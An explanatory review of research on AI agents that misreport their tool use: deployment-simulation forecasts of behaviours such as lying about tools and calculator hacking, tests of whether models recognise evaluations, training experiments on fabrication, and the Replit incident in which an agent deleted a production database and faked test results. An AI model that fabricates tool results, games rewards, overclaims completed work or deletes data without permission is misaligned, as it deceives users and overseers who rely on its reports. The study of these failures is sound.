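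Because the users' messages are real, the forecast doesn't depend on how well a model can imitate a customer. But each conversation gets only one new reply, so the method can't show how the user would react or whether the model would press again after a second refusal. Simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates in preliminary experiments. However, the graders judge only the last reply, so longer simulations may still be needed for habits that develop over several turns.

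The researchers measure a forecast's accuracy by its multiplicative error, which is the larger of two ratios:

error = max(forecast / actual rate, actual rate / forecast).

The forecast error is the larger of the forecast and actual rates divided by the smaller, so a perfect forecast has an error of 1. If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000 turns, forecasts of 20 and 5 both have an error of 2. For the behavior the researchers call "lying about tools", the GPT-5.4 forecast was 198.2 and the actual rate was 206.8, an error of 1.04. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers add half a case to every count and one to the number of turns, so finding no cases in 200,000 turns gives a rate of 0.25 per 100,000.

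The median error across several GPT-5 models was 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

### Rates in ChatGPT conversations

The GPT-5.2 data comes from about 200,000 conversations in December 2025 and January 2026, and the GPT-5.4 data from about 700,000 in March 2026. The rates in the table are cases per 100,000 assistant turns.

| Behavior | What the grader looks for | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error of forecast |
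|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | Misstated tool outputs or invented tool-backed results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | A claim to have finished the task or answered the question, when the model hasn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.09 |
| Calculator hacking | Using the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |
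| Confirmation hacking | Needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.28 |
| Claiming background work | A claim to be working in the background, when the model isn't | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | 1.46 |

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the rate of lying about tools, the category closest to fabricated tool results, more than tripled, to about one turn in 480. Given the sample sizes, the rates correspond to roughly 130 cases for GPT-5.2 and 1,450 for GPT-5.4, so sampling error can't explain the increase. The rate of misrepresented work completion, which would include a false refund report, changed by only 3.1, well within sampling error. Confirmation hacking fell by 61%.

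Williams and colleagues also found that rates often varied more between weeks of one model's deployment than between successive models, possibly because OpenAI changed its instructions to the model. However, the simulation, in which GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, had predicted the increase in lying about tools, so a change in what users asked is unlikely to be the main reason for that increase.

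We can't tell from the published rates whether GPT-5.4 misreported a larger share of its tool use than GPT-5.2 or only used tools more often, because the rates cover all turns, including those that don't call for a tool. If 20% of turns called for a tool, about 1% of those turns would contain a misreport. Counting all turns also helps explain why these rates are so much lower than Advani's, which covered only failed tasks.

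Even a good grader can distort the measured rate of a rare behavior. If it wrongly flagged one honest turn in 1,000, it would add about 100 false cases per 100,000 turns, which is half of GPT-5.4's rate for lying about tools. The researchers used graders that OpenAI had already validated for its safety reports, but they acknowledge that the measurements may be imperfect. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute rates, provided the grader makes similar mistakes on each model.

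The sample also leaves out much of the work that agents do. It covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excludes Enterprise customers, other companies' software built on the models, the coding agent Codex, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. All the rates come from one developer, which also wrote the graders and keeps the conversations private, so outsiders can't recount the cases.

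On average, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's behavior no better than assuming it would behave like GPT-5.2. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 tracked behaviors, which included disallowed content such as harassment. Among the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate on 8. Its biggest advantage was on lying about tools. The researchers revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but they registered the revision before looking at the actual rates.

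### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, in late 2025. If a user asked for a town's population density, for example, the model might type a division into the browser tool and present the result as something it had looked up. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a safety report published with that model, calls the behavior "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests that it spared the model from having to cite a source.

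In OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 models, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behavior. The rate fell to 11.0 per 100,000 turns in GPT-5.2, then rose to 35.2 in GPT-5.4.

The researchers later found that their automated search of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations would have revealed the habit before release. The habit was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT conversations with these models. This result shows that the search can find a fairly common behavior, but it is little evidence that the search would find rarer ones. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

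The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The rate had tripled, but a developer who relied on this forecast would have concluded that the behavior was disappearing.

To find the cause, the researchers ran a second simulation in which GPT-5.4 continued its own real conversations. Because the model and conversations matched those in production, any remaining difference had to come from the test environment or from chance. Comparing the two simulations showed how much using GPT-5.2's conversations had affected the first one's results.

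Most of the error for calculator hacking came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error for any of the 20 behaviors would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was running the model through different software from the production system, and they say they have since fixed this.

This is the reverse of a simulator exploit, because the habit was present with real users but almost absent in simulation. It may have depended on some detail of the browser tool that the test didn't reproduce. A developer can check for this problem by replaying a deployed agent's own conversations in the test environment. If a habit seen in the logs disappears there, the developer can't use that environment to test whether a new version of the agent has lost it.

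Once the environment passes this check, the developer can replay the same real conversations with the checkpoints from before and after simulator training. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 65 cases per 100,000 from one of 207 takes roughly 11,000 turns per checkpoint, and detecting smaller differences takes many more.

OpenAI classifies calculator hacking as reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in training without doing what the developers meant to reward. Neither the paper nor the announcement identifies which reward led to the behavior, so it is unclear whether calculator hacking began as a simulator exploit.

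### Simulating a coding agent's tools

A coding agent's work is harder to replay because its next step can depend on files, online services and the results of hundreds of earlier tool calls. Letting an unreleased model repeat the work on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate the tools. They worked with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent.

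The tool simulator had access to the original session, so it could return the same result when the new model made the same call. It could run commands in a copy of the code from that time, look up past calls and responses in a database, and read from online services without changing anything. The original session also preserved temporary failures, such as a lost connection, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behavior, according to the researchers.

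The simulation's realism was tested by showing a discriminator based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of the last turn and asking which was real. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra resources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A result near 50% shows only that this discriminator couldn't tell real sessions from simulated ones. The researchers had used it to improve the simulator's instructions over eight rounds, although they also strengthened the discriminator along the way. Comparing how often misbehavior occurs in real and simulated sessions is more informative. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, the rates only just matched within the margin of error.

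A developer has to repeat these checks for each new model, partly because the original session is less helpful when the new model takes a different path. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in the test for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models released in July 2026, the discriminator picked the simulated version as the real one only 42% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself the discriminator in that test, so the lower figure could reflect either a less realistic simulation or a better discriminator.

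### Can models recognize a test?

Tests can underestimate how often an assistant misreports its tool use if the assistant recognizes that it is being tested and behaves better. OpenAI notes that this awareness has influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own conversations and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the replayed ones as evaluations. For conventional tests, including coding problems, math questions and tests for scheming, it did so 98.9% to 100% of the time. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

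A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched the chain of thought for reasoning about oversight, which they call metagaming. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of replayed ones, but in 62% of the scheming tests and 76% of the reward-hacking tests.

If a tester makes a refund tool call fail on purpose and the conversation looks artificial, the agent may report the failure more honestly than it would with a customer. Introducing the failure into a replayed real conversation should make the test harder to recognize, though the researchers didn't try this.

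### What outsiders can measure

People outside OpenAI can't use its private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether they could instead use WildChat, the public collection from which Suh and colleagues built their fine-tuned simulator. Sheahan and Carroll had recent OpenAI models write a new last reply in about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of misbehavior in these replies with those in production.

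The average error across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent conversations. Replaying the WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1 also produced calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one. Those conversations date from 2023 and 2024, long before the habit appeared, so a replay can reveal a behavior that is absent from the original conversation.

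WildChat was least reliable for the behaviors most relevant to agents, including lying about tools, misrepresenting work completion and calculator hacking. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for this group than for the other behaviors. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of only 3.6 across all the misalignment categories, though a few extreme cases or a different way of averaging may explain it. They suggest that WildChat's conversations cause the errors, since most are short and few resemble an agent's work with tools.

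Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. They also ran the models with OpenAI's full set of safety systems, which an outsider may not be able to reproduce. An outside test could therefore roughly estimate how often a chatbot misbehaves, but it is a poor way to measure how often an agent misreports its tool use.

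### Later models

OpenAI has continued to track these behaviors, but its later system cards mainly compare forecasts for a new model with forecasts for its predecessor. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports that some estimated rates were higher than GPT-5.4's and others were lower, and warns that the estimates are probably biased. OpenAI then changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly check these forecasts against GPT-5.5's actual rates.

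OpenAI forecast about 30% fewer cases of misrepresented work completion for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5. It ran both models in simulation, so errors caused by the test environment should partly cancel out in the comparison. However, the decrease could be due to chance, because the analysis didn't correct for testing several behaviors at once and its threshold would flag about one in ten behaviors that hadn't changed. OpenAI didn't list lying about tools among the significant changes.

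The simulation contained no calculator hacking. This is encouraging, but the GPT-5.4 simulation had also contained almost none. OpenAI has since changed the simulation, but when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, several of the errors were still too large to be due to chance. Confirming that the behavior is gone requires measuring how often it occurs in real conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The forecast for coding work inside OpenAI was less favorable. In simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission. Monitoring of real internal use found increases of similar size, although absolute rates remained low. In one real case, the model edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, when the script had only inserted the expected answer.

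In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for more severe misbehavior. OpenAI gives overclaimed success as an example of low-severity misbehavior, so this result doesn't show that false reports also halved.

Astra is also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought. Graders that rely on this reasoning may therefore miss more of its false reports, so a lower measured rate could partly reflect worse detection. Developers can avoid this problem by checking many of the agent's claims about tool use against logs of what the tools returned.

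## Tracing fabricated tool results to training

OpenAI's counts show how often its models misreport their tool use, but not where the habit came from. However, its December 2025 post on production evaluations attributes calculator hacking to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. To remove such a habit at its source, a developer has to find out whether training in a simulator caused it and, if so, which flaw was responsible.

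### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose an agent learned to issue refunds in a simulator whose refund tool never failed. In deployment, the tool sometimes returns an error. When this happens, the agent tells some affected customers that their money is on its way. The table lists evidence that could connect these false reports to the simulator, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | In the refund example | What it leaves open |
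|---|---|---|
| Resemblance: the habit looks like the product of a known flaw | The agent ignores errors, and its simulator never returned any | Other causes could produce the same transcript |
| Association: the habit appears in the model trained with the flaw | An earlier model, trained differently, makes fewer false reports | The two models differ in other ways |
| Growth: the habit becomes more frequent during training | False reports rise from 10% to 40% of failed calls over successive checkpoints | Any part of the training could be responsible |
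| Removal: the habit disappears when the developer fixes the flaw and retrains | A copy trained from the same start, with a tool that sometimes fails, stays near 10% | Two training runs can differ by chance |

Growth in a behavior during training is easy to measure if the developer has saved checkpoints. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls while training on a reward for correct final answers. The paper attributes the rise to the reward, which doesn't penalize wasted calls, but the rise alone isn't enough to distinguish the effect of the reward from that of the training tasks.

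Repairing the flaw may eliminate only some of the false reports. If the retrained copy made false reports after 25% of failed calls, the flaw would account for 15 of the 30 points that training had added. The repair also has to change only the flaw. If the developer adds thousands of examples of agents apologizing for failed refunds, the false reports may stop regardless of what caused them.

### Transluce's tests of o3

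*Investigating Truthfulness in a Prerelease o3 Model* (Chowdhury, Johnson et al., 2025), a study by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, tested an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model often claimed to have used a tool for running code, although it had none in these tests. After a human tester noticed this, the researchers had another language model question o3 and other OpenAI models, then used language models to search more than a thousand of these conversations for false claims.

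In one conversation, o3 gave a user a large number that it said was prime and claimed to have checked it with a Python program. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 blamed a copying mistake. When asked for the correct number, it said it had closed the program and lost the number. In another case, which TechSpot also reported, o3 claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT.

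The questioning was designed to provoke false claims, so the counts are weak evidence of how often models make them in ordinary use. The counts are more useful for comparing models, and OpenAI's reasoning models made such claims more often than its GPT models did.

Chowdhury and colleagues proposed several possible causes of the fabricated tool results. Raters may have rewarded claims they couldn't check, or the model may have gone along with users who assumed it could run code. The model may also have trained with a code tool that was missing in the test. The last explanation is consistent with OpenAI's system card for o3, which describes large-scale reinforcement learning and a model that uses tools while it reasons.

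Two further explanations apply mainly to reasoning models. The first is that training rewards correct answers but not admitting that a task is impossible. The second is that the model's reasoning from earlier turns is missing from its context, so it may make up an account when a user asks how it got a number.

The study therefore provides evidence only of resemblance and association. The researchers had neither o3's checkpoints nor its full reasoning, so they couldn't measure whether the behavior grew during training or test a suspected cause by removing it. According to TechSpot, OpenAI said more research was needed to explain why its reasoning models hallucinate more.

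### Fabrication that grew during training

Researchers can investigate further with openly available models because they can train these models themselves. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) built a test from 296 tools, such as one that looks up a restaurant's address. In the no-tool version, the user asks the model to use a tool it doesn't have. In the distractor version, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both versions, the model should say that the necessary tool isn't available.

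When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was asked to look up the Blue Elephant Restaurant, it claimed to have used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". DeepSeek-R1, which judged the responses, also counted calls to the irrelevant tool and attempts to write a new one, so the rates below cover more than fabricated tool results.

Yin and colleagues trained this Qwen model by reinforcement learning on made-up tasks that require several tools and tested a checkpoint every 100 steps. Both hallucination rates rose along with the reward. They then trained another copy with the same data, reward and settings but without a written reasoning step before each action.

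| Model | Hallucination, no tool | Hallucination, distractor | Reward on training-type tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

The researchers conclude that the increase in hallucination is most closely tied to reasoning. But the copy trained without reasoning also learned much less, and it might have hallucinated more if it had reached the same reward. Per point of reward gained, hallucination rose about twice as much in the copy trained with reasoning on the no-tool test, but only about a third more on the distractor test, where that copy's rate had reached the maximum.

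Another comparison avoids this problem because it requires no additional training. Users can turn reasoning on or off in Qwen3-8B without changing its weights. In the distractor test, the model hallucinated 56.8% of the time with reasoning on and 36.2% with it off. In the no-tool test, the rates were 5.4% and 4.1%, a difference of about four questions.

Larger models also hallucinated more with reasoning, though their rates were lower. In the no-tool test, DeepSeek's V3 hallucinated 10.8% of the time and its reasoning model R1 17.6%. Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, hallucinated 1.0% of the time without reasoning and 4.4% with it. The jump to 90.2% therefore doesn't reliably show how training affects a leading model.

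Yin and colleagues also trained the Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems that involve no tools, and both hallucination rates rose again. A developer who finds that fabrication grew during simulator training therefore can't assume that the simulated tools caused it. Testing that would need a control, such as a copy of the model trained for as long on tasks without tools.

Telling the trained agent not to use tools it hadn't been given lowered its no-tool rate only to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and fabricated responses lowered it to 55.8%, but the reward on tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34. Neither result identifies the cause, because both interventions came after the original training.

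Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, reinterprets these experiments without repeating them. The math reward gives zero for every response without the correct number, so Ravikumar argues that training teaches the model always to produce an answer, and that it still produces one when a tool is missing. On this account, fabrication comes mainly from the lack of a reward for declining, and reasoning matters less. The copy trained without reasoning counts against this view, because it got no reward for declining either, yet its fabrication rates rose only a little. But that copy had also improved only a little, so the comparison is inconclusive.

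### Rewards that never pay for declining

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested the effect of such a reward directly in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition math problems, each with an instruction to answer "I don't know" if necessary. In the standard version, every problem was answerable, and the reward was 1 for the correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earned 0.05 on average, compared with 0 for declining to answer.

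After this training, the models almost stopped declining unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models declined at most 1%.

The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct now declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems, and its accuracy on GSM8K was 85% instead of 90%. The smallest model still declined only 4% and needed a larger share of unanswerable problems.

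This is removal evidence, since the researchers changed the training problems and trained again. The change also taught the models to decline, but that is hard to separate here from fixing the flaw, because the flaw was that declining was never rewarded. It is less certain that the models learned when to decline. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also declined 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, but all the answerable questions in the study were about math, so it might have declined answerable factual questions too.

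*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that a modest reward for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers from two other small models. None of these math and question-answering tests involved a failed tool call, so applying their results to refund agents is an inference.

A false refund report is also a positive claim that the grader can't check. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, planted this flaw on purpose. In one task, a model had to say whether a program was correct or buggy. "Correct" always earned a payment b, with no check. "Buggy" earned r, but only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed. If the model finds such an input with probability p, its honest attempts on buggy programs earn p × r on average. Calling a buggy program correct earns b, so training should favor honesty when

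p × r / b > 1.

They tested this rule in seven combinations of model and task, including logic puzzles and math. No training run with a ratio above 1 ended in widespread bluffing, but in six of the seven combinations, runs with a low enough ratio did. The threshold was sometimes a little below 1, because honest attempts can improve during training. On the logic puzzles, where a program can check both verdicts, the researchers also trained models by rewarding only valid proofs. Those models stayed at least 90% honest.

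The same comparison suggests what happens to the refund agent. If a rater rewards a claimed refund as much as a real one, b equals r and the ratio is p, the chance that an honest attempt succeeds, which is below 1 whenever refunds sometimes fail. Bottman and Oblomkov used small language models and an artificial flaw, so their experiments show that such a reward can teach bluffing, but not that any deployed agent learned it this way.

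### Other explanations for a false report

An agent trained in a simulator whose tools never fail gets no practice with errors, and may finish its usual script when one occurs. It can't have earned a reward in training for a false report after a failed call. If lack of practice causes the false reports, they should follow clear error messages, and the training logs should contain no failed calls.

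Some released models don't fit this pattern. The model that Sethi and colleagues tested was almost always honest after an explicit error, but less often when the tool reported success without returning a usable value. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) likewise found fabrication in 35.2% of cases when a tool returned partial data and 16.0% when it returned a denial. Training in a simulator that never returned incomplete data would explain these results better than training in one that never returned errors.

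**Imitation of human text.** Language models learn from text in which people say that they ran a program or phoned a supplier. Imitating such text would naturally explain why o3 claimed to have used a MacBook, since simulated tool output is unlikely to mention that kind of computer. It may also explain why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fabricated tool use before Yin and colleagues trained it, although that model had already had other training. To test for imitation, a developer can return a clear tool error to both the finished agent and the checkpoint from just before simulator training, then compare how often each makes a false report. Imitation alone can't explain an increase during later training, but it can supply the behavior that training then reinforces.

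*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) shows how inaccurate grading can be when graders see only the final answer. On the same 306 runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% with a simple text comparison and 5.6% with a program that checked the tool calls and their results. Human graders who compared answers with a description of the task accepted plausible results from agents that had run no tool, and marked four correct refusals as wrong. Using their judgments as a training reward would have favored fabrication in these cases.

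An agent may learn to fabricate tool results because the simulator's tools never fail or because the grader rewards false reports. If the grader is the cause, the training logs should contain failed calls followed by false reports that scored higher than honest ones. A developer can also test both causes by training four copies of the agent, one for each combination of tools that never fail or sometimes fail and graders that check only the conversation or also the tool log. If the lack of errors is the cause, both copies trained with failing tools should make fewer false reports than the other two. If the grader is the cause, the copy trained with failing tools and a conversation-only grader should make the most, so adding errors to the simulator could make the habit worse.

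An agent may fabricate an account of its tool use because software dropped its earlier reasoning between turns. To test this, a developer can ask the agent how it got a result, once with that reasoning in the context and once without. If the agent invents an account only when the reasoning is missing, the cause is the software that removed it. An agent whose training never included tool errors should misreport a failed call in both cases. Dropped reasoning can't explain a false claim made in the same turn as the supposed tool use, such as o3's first claim to have checked its prime number.

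**Lost context.** In a long task, an error message or an instruction can fall out of the agent's context or lose its influence. *PRBench* (2026) had agents reproduce physics papers. Some ran into errors and then wrote data files with invented values, which the paper attributes partly to agents drifting from their instructions over a long run. A test could place the same error either just before the final report or fifty steps earlier. If lost context is the cause, the earlier error should lead to more false reports. An agent with no practice at handling errors should also make false reports when the error comes just before the final report. Lost context can't fully explain the fabrication in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), where some agents broke rules they had just quoted.

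The software that runs the tools can also cause fabricated results. Gurram found that 13 agents reported tool results without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs, largely because the software accepted a final answer written in the same message as a tool call and never ran the call. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) cites a public bug report in which a model wrote the tool's response itself instead of waiting for it. Changing the software while keeping the model's weights fixed would show how much of the fabrication the software causes. Instructions can also contribute. In Sethi and colleagues' tests, a typical deployment prompt raised fabrication in three models by 6 to 17 percentage points compared with a neutral prompt.

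### Why the Replit case can't settle the cause

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, which runs a community and events for software entrepreneurs. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, said he had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025) reports his claims that the agent also created 4,000 fictional users and lied about test results. Lemkin said he discovered the false test reports when a later processing job failed, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

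The agent's reports of passing tests resemble a simulator exploit. An agent could learn to make such reports if its grader rewarded them without running the tests. But they could also come from imitation, from a test result lost in a long session, or from software that never ran the tests. Accounts of the incident rest mainly on Lemkin's posts and screenshots, which don't establish what the test tool returned. If the tool returned "passed" by mistake, the agent reported its result accurately.

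The agent also said that the database couldn't be restored, but Lemkin recovered the data himself. Fortune (2025) reports that he thought the agent had either made up the answer or not known about the recovery options. The conversation is consistent with both explanations, which require different fixes.

Lemkin also said that the agent finally admitted to lying on purpose. This confession is weak evidence, because a model can invent an explanation of its behavior when questioned, as o3 did with its lost prime number.

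Replit could investigate further by checking the tool logs and then replaying the session many times from the same point, with the test results visible to the agent. If the false reports recurred, the next step would be to compare checkpoints from before and after the suspected training, which only the model's developer can do.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better recovery tools and a planning-only mode for the agent. These measures limit the damage an agent can do whatever the cause of its false reports, so their success wouldn't reveal that cause.

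## Removing a learned habit and checking that it is gone

Safeguards like Replit's do not remove a habit from the agent's weights. Doing so requires more training, and the most direct approach is to fix whatever rewarded the habit.

### Repairing the simulator and retraining

The developer corrects the simulator's flaw and retrains from the checkpoint saved before simulator training. If the fix is complete, nothing in the new run reinforces the habit. In an encouraging experiment by Song and colleagues, replacing a tenth of the math problems was enough to make one model decline most unanswerable questions.

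Retraining from scratch requires a full training run, so a developer may prefer to continue from the current weights in the repaired simulator. This can fail if the agent almost always shows the habit. In the group comparison that Zeng and colleagues used, an action becomes less likely only if another rollout in the group scores higher. Suppose the refund tool fails in all eight rollouts of a task. If every rollout contains a false refund report and scores 0, every advantage is 0 and the agent learns nothing from the group. An agent that reports falsely after 90% of failed calls will produce at least one honest report in 57% of such groups (1 − 0.9⁸). At 99%, only 8% of groups contain one. Fine-tuning the agent on some honest reports first would make them more frequent, so that later training could reinforce them.

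The trigger also has to occur often enough. If the repaired tool fails in 0.5% of conversations, like the real payment service in the earlier example, a run of 64,000 conversations contains only 320 failures. The developer can make the tool fail more often than the real one does, but the agent also needs plenty of calls that succeed, or it may learn to report a failure without trying the tool.

### Continuing to train on real interactions

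Training on real people avoids the flaws of a simulated user. This was long impractical because the usual methods needed 100,000 conversations or more. In *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*, Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues (2011) used a method that needs far fewer conversations because it estimates an action's value from results in similar situations. Their telephone system recommended restaurants and pubs in Cambridge. It started with random actions and updated its policy after each call. Paid callers pressed 1 if they thought they had completed their assigned task and 0 if not. After 680 calls, the system's success rate wasn't significantly different from that of a policy trained on a simulator.

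But the callers' ratings were unreliable. Over 2,960 calls, they rated 57% of the incomplete tasks as successes. The figure was 26% for a system that acted at random and 68% for the simulator-trained policy. Gašić and colleagues suggest that failures are harder to notice when a system otherwise behaves sensibly. If so, the reward becomes less reliable as the agent improves.

Two years later, Gašić, Breslin and colleagues trained a policy only on calls where the rating agreed with a program's check of the task, which left 1,081 of the first 1,274 calls (*On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction*, 2013). They then tested this policy and two simulator-trained ones with about 400 calls each.

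| Training | Success with people |
|---|---|
| About 1,000 calls with people | 96.8% |
| 10,000 simulated conversations | 93.5% |
| 100,000 simulated conversations | 91.2% |

The policy trained on people did significantly better than the other two. The researchers suggest that the policy trained longer in simulation may have overfitted to the simulator, but the difference between the two simulator-trained policies could be due to chance. The success rates also appear to be based on the callers' own judgments.

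None of these policies began with a habit learned in a simulator, so the trials show only that training on people can avoid simulator exploits. They don't show whether it can remove an exploit a policy has already learned. The filter also needs a known task to check against. A shop doesn't know in advance what its customers want, so it would have to check against payment records instead.

Some companies now train coding agents on real use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, turns users' reactions into rewards and can release a new version of its agent every five hours. In the company's own randomized comparison, the measure of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The post gives no margins of error.

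Composer also picked up new exploits in production. Cursor had been discarding examples that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by emitting broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as negative. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

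Real users therefore don't protect against errors in how the developer turns their behavior into a score. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in production because users trying to get something done will object. That is plausible when the user can see the problem. Composer gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, whereas a customer may not notice for days that a refund hasn't arrived.

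### Rewarding honest reports when tools are broken

A developer can also target the trigger directly, by breaking the agent's tools on purpose and rewarding the agent for reporting the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training GPT-5 Thinking this way. Some coding tasks lacked necessary network access or hardware. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the browsing tool, made it return error codes, or removed the image that a question was about. OpenAI rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete the task.

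The table shows the share of each reasoning model's responses that OpenAI counted as deceptive, generally meaning they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. The figures for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 come from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 system card, and the tests may have changed between the two cards.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing tool returns errors | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
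| Impossible coding task | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Missing image, free answer format | 87% | 9% | 34.1% | 54% |
| Missing image, strict answer format | – | – | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Real conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |

(For o3 and GPT-5, OpenAI published a single missing-image figure that doesn't separate the two formats.)

The drop from o3 to GPT-5 is large, but the two models differ in many ways, and OpenAI doesn't report results for a version of GPT-5 trained without the broken tools. The biggest improvements were also on tests that closely resembled the training. On AbstentionBench, a public set of questions that a model should decline, GPT-5 declined 53%, compared with 44% for o3.

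GPT-5.2 shows how this remedy can fail. With broken browsing tools, its rate was almost the same as GPT-5.1's. But when an image was missing and the instructions said something like "Only output an integer", it made up an answer 88.8% of the time. OpenAI attributes this to the model following such instructions more strictly instead of declining. A developer who had retested only the broken browser would have missed this failure. The rise in the coding test is less worrying, because in some tasks that didn't match the code, the model tried to write the whole program from scratch instead of falsely claiming success.

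Meanwhile, the rate in real conversations fell from 7.7% to 1.6%. These rates are much higher than the rates for false tool reports alone because they also include invented facts and overconfident answers. Results from artificial tests and real traffic can move in opposite directions, so a developer needs to check both.

Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* used a trigger unlike the broken tools. The model's instructions gave it a goal, and the researchers counted how often it reported a false value. GPT-5 did so in 3% of runs, and in 21% when the instructions stressed the goal. The figures for o3 were 0% and 1%, although o3 was more deceptive on average across Apollo's tests.

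### Training the agent to admit shortcuts

The least direct remedy is to leave the habit in place and train the agent to disclose it. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on conversations in which it answered factual questions, sometimes wrongly, and admitted its mistakes when asked. They then gave it tasks with a hidden objective alongside the user's request. When they questioned it afterwards, it tended to reveal the hidden objective, even when instructed to conceal it.

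The training data included the wrong answers as well as the admissions, so the researchers knowingly made the model less accurate on those questions. A developer who used this method on false refund reports could strengthen the agent's habit of making them while teaching it to admit them. Training only on the admissions would avoid this.

*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025) describes a related approach, which adds disclosure but may not remove the behavior. Disclosure can still help. If the refund agent tells the customer that the money is on its way, then reports to the shop that the call failed, an employee can issue the refund, although the customer has still read something false.

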